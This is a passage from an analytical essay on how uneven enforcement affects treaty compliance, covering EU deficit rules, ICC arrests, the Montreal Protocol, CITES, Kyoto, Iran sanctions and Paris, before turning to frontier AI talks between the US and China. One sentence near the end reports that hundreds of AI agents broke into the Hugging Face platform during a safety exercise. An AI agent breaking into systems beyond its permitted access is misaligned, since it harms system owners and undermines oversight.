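An unpunished violation may change a government's estimate of its own chance of being penalized. Suppose that, as in the ten-state example, a state gains 4 by violating and loses 10 if penalized. It complies as long as it thinks its chance of being penalized is above 0.4. If it has seen five penalties in ten comparable cases, it might estimate that chance at 0.5. Two more cases without a penalty lower the estimate to five in twelve, or 0.42. A third lowers it to five in thirteen, or 0.38, and the state violates. But if those three violators had an ally with a veto and this state has none, their cases are not comparable, and its estimate should stay at 0.5.

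A government may also react to the violation itself, whether or not anyone punishes it. A country that cut its tariffs in return for a neighbour's cut has less reason to keep them low once the neighbour raises its own. This is reciprocity, and it should end when the neighbour complies again.

Finally, a government may respect a rule less because others apply it inconsistently, as Franck's theory of legitimacy predicts.

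| Route | What the government reacts to | Evidence that would point to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected penalty | Impunity of states like itself | Violations rise among states with similar protection and fall when punishment resumes |
| Lost reciprocity | The other state's violation | The response targets the violator and matches the harm it did |
| Lost legitimacy | Different treatment without a good reason | Violations rise even among states whose own risks and benefits have not changed |

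Two governments can also violate the same rule without either influencing the other, as when a recession raises many countries' deficits at once. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who faces punishment.

### Experiments with unequal punishment

Most of these experiments use a public-goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common account. Every contribution raises the group's total earnings but returns less to the contributor than they put in, so each player earns most by contributing nothing.

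In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace studied what happens when players have unequal power to punish. Players in groups of four made contributions, saw what each member had contributed, and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In the unequal groups, one player's punishment did more damage per unit spent than that of any of the other three. The researchers tested four unequal arrangements and two equal ones, taking account of the group's average punishing power.

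Unequal groups cooperated and earned as much as equal ones. The published abstract reports that strong players contributed about as much as weak players, but punished and earned more. A 2007 version of the paper reported that strong players contributed less, so the finding about their conduct is less certain than the finding about the group. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* tested a more extreme case, in which only one member of each group could punish. This produced as much cooperation as letting everyone punish, and higher group profits.

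A treaty can therefore work even if one state does most of the punishing, as long as that state punishes free riders and contributes its own share. But the strong players in the 2010 experiment could still lose money to weak ones, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any penalty against itself.

In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) had 120 students play a two-player game. Each player chose how long to cooperate, and whoever stopped first earned a bonus. A weak player could pay one unit to take one from the partner, while a strong player could pay one to take six. Both types cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones, but strong players who punished a partner did not get more cooperation in the next round. Players may have been responding to what a strong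 partner could do. If so, a powerful state could deter others without punishing them, but it would have less reason to restrain itself when dealing with weak states.

Dickinson, Dutcher and Rodet (2015) came closer to the treaty problem in *Observed Punishment Spillover Effects* by exempting some players from punishment. The 144 participants played in groups of three, with ten tokens each per round. A token was worth 2.5 cents to its owner if kept, or 1.25 cents to every group member if contributed. When fines applied, a player who contributed fewer than five tokens had a 50% chance of losing 12.5 cents. Contributing nothing instead of five tokens saved 6.25 cents and risked an average fine of 6.25 cents, so a player who cared only about average earnings would have been indifferent between the two. The table gives average contributions out of ten.

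| Rules | First set of groups | Second set of groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fines | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| Fines for the first set only | 3.88 | 1.51 |
| Fines for everyone | 4.08 | 4.32 |

The exempt players gave less than half as much as those who faced fines, and the gap disappeared when the fines applied to everyone. This supports the idea that protected states violate more. The exempt players also gave less than in the game without fines, but that game always came first and contributions usually fall as people keep playing, so the exemption may not have caused the drop.

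Each player in the second set also learned whether a counterpart in the first set had paid a fine. Exempt players who were new to fines cut their contributions by 0.62 tokens on average after seeing one. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that these players took the fine as a sign that other people were free riding and thought it acceptable. For new players who could be fined themselves, the statistical model estimates that seeing a fine raised contributions at first, but that the effect reversed after about five rounds. Players in both groups who had already played a game with fines barely reacted. Governments have watched enforcement for decades, so one more visible case may change their behaviour very little.

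In *Procedural justice in punishment systems*, Van Prooijen, Gallucci and Toeset (2008) ran two experiments with a group-based trust game to test how people react when others escape a punishment that they themselves face. Participants cooperated less when only some group members would face punishment for defecting than when all or none of them would. A lower expected penalty cannot explain why they cooperated less than in the game without punishment, where nobody expected a penalty. Van Prooijen and colleagues found that inconsistent punishment made people feel less like members of the group, and that this feeling accounted for the fall in cooperation.

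The experiments are good evidence for the legitimacy route among individuals, but finance ministry officials may not care about belonging as students do. The experiments last an hour or two, involve small sums and mostly give players no way to leave. Governments answer to voters, courts and industries, and they know which other governments they are dealing with. The experiments show that exemption and inconsistency can reduce cooperation, but they cannot be used to estimate how large the effects are among states.

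### The European Union's deficit rules

The Stability and Growth Pact, which European Union governments agreed in 1997, requires members to keep their annual budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). The European Commission, the Union's executive, monitors compliance and recommends action, and the Council, here made up of national finance ministers, decides. A euro member that ignores repeated instructions can eventually be fined, but the ministers who vote on the fine may need leniency themselves one day.

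Portugal was the first country to face the EU's excessive deficit procedure, in 2002. It raised taxes and used one-off measures to report a deficit below the limit. In 2003 the Council found that Germany and France also had excessive deficits. That November the Commission asked the Council to move both countries a step closer to fines. Too few ministers agreed, and the Council suspended the procedures in return for promises to cut the deficits. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected.

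The Union's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004, but it also held that the Council had no duty to adopt the Commission's recommendations. Critics thought the rules were applied more strictly to Portugal than to France and Germany, the two largest euro economies. The suspicion is reasonable, but Portugal's procedure never reached the stage at which the Council spared the other two, so the cases are not directly comparable.

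The table compares euro members before and after the suspension, using Eurostat's later revised figures. "Near" means within about 0.1 percentage points of 3%, close enough that a revision can move a member from one side of 3% to the other.

| Deficit above 3% of GDP? | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Near | Yes | Yes | No |
| Greece | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
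| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Portugal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near |
| Netherlands | No | Near | No | No |
| Austria, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Spain | No | No | No | No |

The lack of punishment does not seem to have led more countries to exceed the deficit limit soon after 2003. The same five were clearly above it in 2003 and 2005, and by 2007 only Greece was. Austria also exceeded it in 2004, on figures that include railway debt the government took over. The Netherlands and Spain had objected to the suspension, but afterwards the Dutch deficit shrank and Spain ran a surplus.

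Strong growth in 2006 and 2007 helped every government, so the table cannot rule out a small effect. Italy, Greece and Portugal might have cut their deficits sooner if the Council had been stricter with France and Germany. But all three had exceeded the limit before the suspension, so it did not cause their original violations.

The suspension had a clearer effect on the rules. In 2005 governments amended the pact to give members longer deadlines and take more account of their circumstances. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since states that want to avoid penalties can weaken a rule instead of violating it.

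The second dispute concerned Spain and Portugal, whose economies are much smaller than Germany's or France's. In July 2016 the Council found that neither country had taken effective action to correct its deficit. Each could have been fined up to 0.2% of GDP, or roughly €2 billion for Spain. The Commission recommended cancelling the fines because of the difficult economic conditions and the two countries' reforms, and the Council agreed in August. The rules allowed such a reduction, so the decision was lawful. But two months before the finding, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker had said that France received leeway "because it is France", which is not a valid ground for leeway under the pact.

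Portugal's deficit fell from 4.4% of GDP in 2015 to about 2% in 2016. Spain's fell from more than 5% to about 3% in 2017. Their economies were recovering, and both governments still had to worry about lenders and about losing European funds. If cancelling the fines encouraged them to spend more, other influences outweighed that effect.

*Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) provides a longer record, a database of how well members met the pact's four main rules from 1998 to 2019. The database ignores most legal exceptions, which suits a study of selective enforcement because an enforcer cannot improve a favored member's score by excusing its violations. Larch and Santacroce describe overall compliance as mixed. A VoxEU article based on the same project adds that tailoring the rules to individual countries did not improve compliance across the board, although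 reformers had expected governments to feel more committed to such rules.

Governments changed the rules again in 2024. In a survey for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter of national fiscal watchdogs thought their own country was likely to meet its 2026 spending target in full. Low compliance across so many countries is easier to explain by generally weak enforcement than by resentment of the leniency shown to France. No government, even one that has never received special treatment, confidently expects a fine.

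### Hosting a wanted leader

ICC members must arrest anyone on their territory for whom the court has issued a warrant, but four of them let a wanted leader enter and leave without arrest.

| Host | Visitor | Visit | The court's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Omar al-Bashir of Sudan | June 2015 | Found a violation in 2017 but did not refer it |
| Jordan | Omar al-Bashir | March 2017 | Found a violation and referred it; appeal judges cancelled the referral in 2019 |
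| Mongolia | Vladimir Putin of Russia | September 2024 | Found a violation and referred it to the members' Assembly |
| Hungary | Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel | April 2025 | Found a violation and referred it to the members' Assembly |

In a referral, the court asks the Assembly of States Parties or the Security Council to respond. Under the Rome Statute, the Assembly cannot fine or expel a member for failing to make an arrest, and the Council had ignored earlier referrals about al-Bashir's travels. All four hosts were therefore very unlikely to face a penalty from the court's own system.

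Judges at the International Criminal Court declined to refer South Africa for failing to arrest Omar al-Bashir, partly because South African courts had already ruled against their government and a referral would achieve little. They later referred Jordan for failing to arrest him when he visited. In May 2019 the appeal judges agreed that Jordan had violated its duty, but held that the lower judges had wrongly treated it differently from South Africa in similar circumstances. They cancelled Jordan's referral, which made enforcement more even but left neither country facing any further consequence.

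South Africa's later conduct is the best evidence that states do not simply imitate violators who go unpunished. In 2015 a Pretoria court ordered the government to keep al-Bashir in the country while the court considered his arrest, but he flew home from a military air base. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in 2016 that failing to arrest him had been unlawful. When South Africa prepared to host Putin at a summit in 2023, the main opposition party went to court to demand his arrest. President Cyril Ramaphosa argued that arresting Putin would amount to a declaration of war on Russia, and Putin took part by video instead.

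South Africa faced no international penalty for hosting al-Bashir, so a theory based only on such penalties would predict a second violation, but domestic courts had made one much harder. Because Putin did not come, South Africa never had to choose between defying its courts and offending Russia, and we do not know whether it would have arrested him.

Malawi reversed its position even faster. It hosted al-Bashir in October 2011, but the following year it refused to let him attend an African Union summit and lost the right to host the meeting. Its new president, Joyce Banda, worried that foreign donors would react badly. Fear of a penalty from outside the treaty could therefore encourage compliance even though the treaty's own bodies had done nothing.

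Mongolia had strong reasons of its own to host Putin, as did Hungary to host Netanyahu. Mongolia depends heavily on Russian fuel, and its government mentioned its energy supplies when it explained why it had not arrested Putin. Orbán, a close ally of Netanyahu, invited him to Hungary the day after the International Criminal Court announced the warrant for his arrest. Both governments may have been reassured that earlier hosts went unpunished, but Mongolia's energy needs and Orbán's friendship with Netanyahu better explain why they hosted these leaders.

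Tajikistan hosted Putin 13 months after Mongolia did. We would expect this if governments learn from seeing others go unpunished, but Tajikistan also depends on Russia for security and jobs. A fair test would have to count the visits that never took place, because a list of hosts leaves out members that told a wanted leader to stay away. For example, Putin missed a 2025 summit in Brazil, and a Kremlin aide cited the warrant as one reason.

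Inconsistent support for the warrants may have weakened the International Criminal Court's legitimacy more than the four visits did. France supported the court after it issued the warrant for Putin, but in November 2024 France said that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel had not joined the court. Russia is not a member either, so a government that wants to host Putin can now cite France's statement. The statement can't explain the earlier refusals to make arrests, though, because Mongolia's reliance on Russian fuel and Jordan's decision to host al-Bashir both came before it.

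### Criticism from friends and rivals

Public criticism is often the only penalty human rights bodies can impose on governments. Hafner-Burton's 2008 article *Sticks and Stones* compared criticism by campaign groups, news media and international organisations with governments' conduct in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After criticism, governments often reduced some abuses but continued or increased others. They were more likely to improve political rights than to stop killings and torture.

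This is partly because some reforms are easier than others. A president can announce an election more quickly than he can gain control of an abusive police force. He may also hold the election to satisfy foreign critics and then use violence to win it. A study that measured only political rights would count this as a success. But the figures do not prove that criticism caused the violence, because campaigners tend to criticise governments whose conduct is already getting worse.

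In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) found that governments were milder towards their strategic partners than towards other states in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. In this process, governments examine one another's human rights records and recommend changes, and the government under review must say publicly whether it accepts each recommendation. They compared more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two rounds with military alliances, arms sales, aid and similarities in foreign policy between states.

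When friends did criticise, though, the target was more likely to accept their recommendations than recommendations with the same content from states with weaker ties to it. Because the content was the same, it is less likely that friends succeeded only by asking for easier changes. A government may find a friend's criticism harder to dismiss as hostile, and ignoring it may put a valuable relationship at risk. In this setting, selective enforcement spares a government criticism from the states that would influence it most.

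A government may accept a recommendation to please an ally and then do nothing, so the study is better evidence of diplomatic influence than of compliance. According to the University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, Terman's later book argues that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work and can make abuses worse. A leader can present rivals' criticism as an attack on the country, much as Kenya's accused leaders did with the ICC.

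Outside criticism sometimes works. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports research in which criticism by human rights organisations improved protection from abuses such as torture when local groups were active or when foreign governments and international bodies joined in. The effect was stronger when both happened. This fits Terman and Voeten's result if the governments that join in include some whose support the target needs.

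### Can partial enforcement still deter?

Few people who order atrocities will appear before the ICC, but a small chance of a severe penalty can still deter someone who has little to gain. Criminal charges can also damage a leader's standing abroad before any arrest.

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, tested whether the court reduced deliberate killings of civilians. They studied countries with experience of civil war between 1989 and 2011 and counted killings by governments and rebel groups separately. Controlling for other influences on violence, they examined whether killings fell after a government joined the court, after the court's prosecutor became involved, and after the country outlawed the crimes the court prosecutes. In corrected tables published later, the rebel analysis covers 1,396 observations of 260 groups and controls for each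 group's strength and the number of civilians the government was killing.

Jo and Simmons concluded that the court could deter some governments, and also rebels who wanted recognition as legitimate rulers. A rebel leader who hopes to govern needs foreign governments to deal with him, so he has more reason to care about a warrant than one who lives by looting. The court did not convict anyone until 2012, after the period they studied. If it reduced killings before then, fear of investigation and disgrace must have mattered more than the prospect of a long sentence. In a summary for OpenGlobalRights, they said they had found "just enough evidence" to justify international support for the court.

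Critics on the same website argued that an earlier version used shaky methods and that any effect was far smaller than Jo and Simmons had claimed. The main difficulty, which also affects Simmons and Danner's findings, is that a government trying to end a war may both join the court and kill fewer civilians. Prosecutors also tend to get involved when violence is at its worst, and it may then fall for other reasons.

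Comparing governments with rebels helps a little in testing whether killings fell only because wars were ending. If they did, we might expect both sides to become less violent similarly. An effect that is stronger among groups with more to gain from foreign approval is harder to explain by peace alone. But those groups may also be more likely to negotiate, so the comparison does not rule out that explanation. The data on killings are also imperfect because they rely heavily on reports from war zones and leave out groups that killed fewer than 25 civilians in a year.

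I would not infer from the study that selective enforcement is harmless. The study compares members that were more or less exposed to the court, but it does not measure how leaders reacted when the court failed to pursue someone else. Leaders who depended on foreign approval had the most to lose from a warrant, while those with powerful protectors had less reason to worry about one.

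## Treaty rules that make enforcement more even, and what they cost

Some treaties fix in advance what happens to violators or non-members, which leaves governments less room to choose whom to punish. Four such designs have been in use long enough to judge: the Montreal Protocol's trade bans and compliance committee, the wildlife trade convention's suspensions, the Kyoto Protocol's fixed penalties, and the voting rule that restored UN sanctions on Iran. Each made some step of enforcement depend less on alliances, but governments usually regained discretion at another step.

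### A trade ban that made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also bans parties from trading these chemicals, or products containing them, with states that have not joined. The ban applies without a complaint or vote, so parties have little room to exempt friendly states.

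Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties for much of the treaty's success. Non-parties benefit from a healthier ozone layer anyway, but the ban gave them something to lose by staying out. Enforcing it would also have benefited the parties, because CFC production could otherwise have moved to non-parties and undone their cuts. This made the threat easier to believe, and Barrett says the parties never had to carry it out.

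Such a ban grows stronger as more states join. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 identical states, trade with each partner is worth 1, and staying out of the treaty saves 20. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If 50 others have joined, the last undecided state gets 50 by joining and 69 by staying out (20 plus trade with 49 outsiders). If 70 others have joined, it gets 70 by joining and only 49 by staying out. Once membership passes the tipping point of 60, every state does better inside the treaty, so the treaty is self-enforcing.

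When membership is below the tipping point, the same ban keeps states out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, therefore stress the importance of a minimum number of members. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption, had ratified it. In their laboratory experiment, groups attempted a trade link more often when any single player could impose it, but succeeded more often when a majority had to support it. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that outsiders may retaliate with tariffs, which makes the link riskier.

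India was planning to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and other countries offered to help pay for the phase-out. Rich parties had set up a fund for this in 1990 and had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. India's decision therefore does not show whether the ban would have worked without the money.

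### Russia misses a deadline

The Montreal Protocol also has a compliance procedure for parties that break the rules, because the ban on trade with outsiders doesn't address them. Another party, the secretariat or the violator can bring a case to a committee of ten parties. On the committee's advice, the full meeting of the parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the violator's rights.

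*Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes the procedure's first serious test. Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and a duty to phase out CFCs by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 it warned that it would miss the deadline and asked for up to five more years. The committee treated the warning as a self-reported case, so no government had to accuse Russia. It noted that nothing in the treaty allowed it to extend one party's deadline.

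In December 1995 the parties recommended international aid for Russia and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that, by the parties' established practice, a single objection did not prevent consensus. The decision stood, so a violator acting alone could not veto its own penalty.

The drafting restored much of the discretion. Several developing countries, which competed with Russia to sell the chemicals, wanted to stop its exports to the developing world. The compromise in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allows Russia to supply certain former Soviet states if they do not resell the chemicals, but does not explicitly ban its other exports. Russia nevertheless told the secretariat that it was restricting exports to developing countries.

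Funding gave the parties more influence over Russia. Under the decision, payments were to stop if the committee had unresolved questions about Russia's reports or conduct, and an international fund, the Global Environment Facility, released its grants in instalments. Ten donor countries later pledged $19 million, on top of $10 million from the fund, to close Russia's factories, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*. The companies received the money after the closures were confirmed, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

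The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia missed its interim targets for 1999 and 2000 but closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000. Russia in effect took the five extra years that the parties had refused to grant it.

The parties' actions only partly explain Russia's eventual compliance. A World Bank project document shows that Russian production of ozone-depleting chemicals had already fallen by about 90%, from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998. Economic collapse explains much of that drop. The treaty's technical panel thought that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by bankrupting the companies, though thousands of people could lose their jobs. The clearest effect of the donors' money was to close factories that might have restarted if the economy recovered. In 1998 Russia still had half of the world's capacity for making CFCs and halons, a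 related group of chemicals.

Countries that had paid for their own phase-outs on time could reasonably ask why Russia received millions of dollars after missing the deadline. The aid was lawful because the treaty lists financial help among its responses to violations, and inability to comply is a relevant reason to treat violators differently. But a government can exaggerate its inability if doing so brings in money. Paying only for confirmed closures reduced this risk. Russia thought the rules were too harsh because it was supposed to contribute to the fund for developing countries, while Brazil, which was richer by some measures, could draw on it.

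### Suspending wildlife trade

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has 185 parties (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Its Standing Committee, a group of governments, can recommend that all parties stop trading some or all listed species with a violator. *Enforcing CITES* (Sand, 2013) counts these suspensions among the convention's most innovative and least known features.

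CITES can suspend trade in listed species with a party that fails to submit annual trade reports for three years in a row without adequate justification. According to a CITES committee document, a party without adequate wildlife laws can also face a suspension, which takes effect after 60 days unless the party makes real progress first. The secretariat can see for itself when a report is missing, so these cases do not depend on a government being willing to complain.

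Some suspensions have produced quick results. CITES suspended Thailand's trade in listed species in 1991 and restored it the following year, after Thailand passed a new wildlife law. In March 2023 it suspended Mexico's commercial trade in listed species because Mexico had done too little to stop illegal fishing that was killing the last vaquita porpoises. That suspension ended within three weeks, when Mexico submitted a better plan, though submitting a plan is easier than policing the fishing grounds.

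Other suspensions last for decades. Djibouti has been under a suspension of commercial trade since April 2004 because of its laws, and of all trade since January 2018 because of missing reports, according to a list kept by Japan's trade ministry, METI. A country that exports little wildlife loses little by ignoring such a penalty.

A list of current suspensions makes suspensions look less effective than they are. Suppose CITES suspends five countries a year, of which four comply after one year and the fifth holds out for 20. At any time, the list will contain about four quick compliers and 20 holdouts. About 83% of the countries on it will be holdouts, although 80% of those suspended comply within a year. The list also leaves out governments that acted within the 60 days. Measuring the success rate fairly would require following every warning from the start, and also checking whether new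 laws changed anything in practice.

Large traders can be suspended too, as Mexico and, in 1992, Italy were. But suspensions triggered by paperwork failures fall hardest on countries with weak administrations. A large trader usually files its reports on time, so a case against it tends to require a political judgement about its conduct. In 2018 the Standing Committee found that Japan had broken the rules by landing sei whale meat from the high seas. Japan promised to stop issuing the permits, and the committee held off recommending a suspension. That was a reasonable response, though Japan's importance may also have influenced the decision.

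Importing countries can also protect an exporting country from a trade suspension. The campaign group Rise for Animals cites a claim that countries that buy monkeys from Cambodia were largely responsible for blocking a proposal to suspend that trade. The group opposes the trade, so its account needs checking against the committee's records, but the buyers did have a commercial reason to resist a suspension.

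Suspension can also lead a party to leave a treaty. CITES recommended suspending trade with the United Arab Emirates in 1985, and the country left the convention in 1988 before rejoining in 1990. Non-members can trade with CITES parties only if they supply comparable permits, so leaving did not restore normal trade.

The system's legal basis is also weak. Voigt and Scanlon point out that the compliance guidelines are not legally binding. Former secretariat staff told them that Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official records, often questioned the basis for sanctions. Voigt and Scanlon also describe a recent analysis that found the parties prefer support to sanctions.

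### Kyoto's fixed penalties and Canada's exit

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Expert reviewers checked each country's figures and could refer problems to an enforcement branch of ten people, who did not formally represent their governments. The consequences were largely fixed in advance. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every excess tonne, write a plan for doing so, and stop selling emission permits.

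The branch did enforce the rules on measurement and reporting. Between 2008 and 2011 it suspended Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from emissions trading, and they regained access after fixing the problems. None was among the largest emitters. In 2008 the branch also examined Canada for missing the deadline to set up its permit registry, but dropped the case because the registry was by then in place.

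Canada's emissions were a much larger problem. The country had promised to cut them to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 25% above it, not counting forests and land use. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion and that Canada would leave. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the period. The branch could judge compliance only after final accounts came in several years later, when Canada was no longer a party.

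The penalty might have had no effect even if Canada had stayed. Three years before Canada left, Barrett called it a "phantom" penalty, because a violator could insist on a more generous limit for the next period before agreeing to take part. Canada had already said it would not accept a second target, so the surcharge had no target to apply to. Making the consequences legally binding also required an amendment, which the parties never adopted.

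Barrett also doubted that the parties would suspend a major permit trader. Excluding a large seller raises the permit price for buyers, and excluding a large buyer lowers it for sellers, so either suspension would hurt some compliant countries. Barrett contrasted this with the European Union's threat of tariffs on Florida citrus and other goods, which led the United States to lift its unlawful steel tariffs in 2003. The EU could act without American consent, but few states have the economic power to make such a threat effective.

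Canada had reasons to leave besides the automatic penalty, which was weak. Leaving cost much less than complying, and Kent also complained that the treaty did not cover the largest emitters, the United States and China.

In practice, a treaty cannot penalise a party by more than the party would lose by leaving. Suppose a state would lose 14 by complying, 20 by violating the treaty and being penalised, and 2 by leaving. It leaves, and would still leave if the penalty were 200. If it would lose 16 by leaving, it would comply. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban increased what a party would lose by leaving, which gave the protocol's compliance committee a stronger position than Kyoto's enforcement branch had. Werksman mentions the prospect of trade restrictions among the reasons Russia stayed in the Montreal Protocol.

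Canada was the only country to leave Kyoto. A 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period met their targets, nine of them with the help of purchased credits. That record provides little evidence about whether the penalties worked, because many targets were easy to meet. Russia only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and in 2005 they were already 29% below it.

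### Sanctions that nobody could veto

Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and ended the sanctions in six earlier resolutions. Western governments expected that Russia or China would veto any later attempt to bring the sanctions back, so the resolution lets any participant in the deal start their return by notifying the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The sanctions then return unless the Council passes a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member can therefore veto continued relief from the sanctions but not their return. The WTO's rule for adopting panel reports works in a similar way.

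This changed only the decision on the penalty and left open who could start the process. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the device, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal in 2018. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected or did not support the claim, and the Council took no further action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time, three weeks before the mechanism was due to expire.

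Russia and China say that the notice was invalid and that the sanctions therefore never legally returned. They argue that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their commitments by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. The Europeans reply that they started the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits. Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant, which favours the Europeans. But under the deal, the notification is supposed to include a description of the complaining state's good-faith efforts to use the dispute procedure first, so the objection has some basis, though no court has ruled on it.

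The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal shifted control over sanctions from the states that could block them to the states that could start the process. The Europeans waited more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits before using it, which left room for diplomacy but also let them choose when to act. When the United States abandoned the deal, Iran could not use snapback against it, because snapback could only restore sanctions on Iran.

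Since Security Council sanctions bind all UN members, Iran could not escape them by leaving the deal. Reversing the vote kept Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions, but governments still have to carry them out. Both countries refuse to recognise the sanctions and have kept the UN from monitoring them.

### Why the Paris Agreement has no penalties

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own climate target and has no penalty for missing it. Foster (2024), in *General and Conceptual Issues*, places it in a new generation of environmental treaties that leave out the sanctions available under the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Kyoto Protocol. Foster defends this approach, arguing that problems such as climate change need continuous review of many governments' actions, while a dispute between two governments usually comes late and covers only a narrow question.

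Negotiators also doubted that governments would accept anything harsher. In interviews for *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* (2024), three of them said that many governments at first wanted a compliance committee that would act only when a party reported itself. The governments eventually agreed that the committee could open some cases on its own, but a proposal to let one party bring a case against another was "shut down immediately by some parties". Governments feared public accusations, and a state that accuses another may invite scrutiny of its own record.

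The Paris Agreement probably lost little by not letting states file complaints against each other. The same chapter counts only 12 such cases across all environmental compliance committees. Nine arose under a single treaty on environmental assessment and concerned projects with cross-border effects, such as power plants. In the only climate case, South Africa complained in 2006, on behalf of developing countries, that several parties to the Kyoto Protocol had not submitted progress reports on time. The responsible committee could not get enough votes to act on most of them.

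The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has 12 members and must open a case when a party has not submitted a climate target or a required report. The party's allies and trading partners cannot stop it from opening one. Cases are therefore opened more evenly than under most treaties, because the same rule applies to large emitters and small island states. The committee can offer advice, recommend a plan and state publicly that a document is missing, but it cannot judge whether a target is ambitious enough or punish a country for missing its target.

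In return, almost every state joined, including China and India, which had no emission limits under Kyoto. Without penalties, governments had less reason to weaken the rules, but a government that sets its own target can choose an easy one. Barrett told Inside Climate News that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders" when India announced plans to double its coal production shortly before the agreement.

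The Paris Agreement dropped penalties, but the United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement's compliance committee can only offer help, so it has little influence over a government that chooses not to comply. Only about a dozen parties had submitted their new climate targets by the February 2025 deadline. The committee can treat all the late parties alike, but any that ignore it risk little more than embarrassment.

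## What this means for an agreement on frontier AI

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it does not limit how powerful a system may be. Evidence about how states would react to uneven enforcement of such a limit therefore has to come from analogous treaties on courts, nuclear inspections, trade and the environment. Those treaties can survive some violations, but many people who want strict limits on AI fear that a single violation could do irreversible harm.

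### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which they promise only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

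In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that to set up the channel, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. He expects a likely trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, during a safety exercise. The channel could reveal accidents, but a government that deliberately broke a limit would be unlikely to report itself.

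Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).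 It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue.

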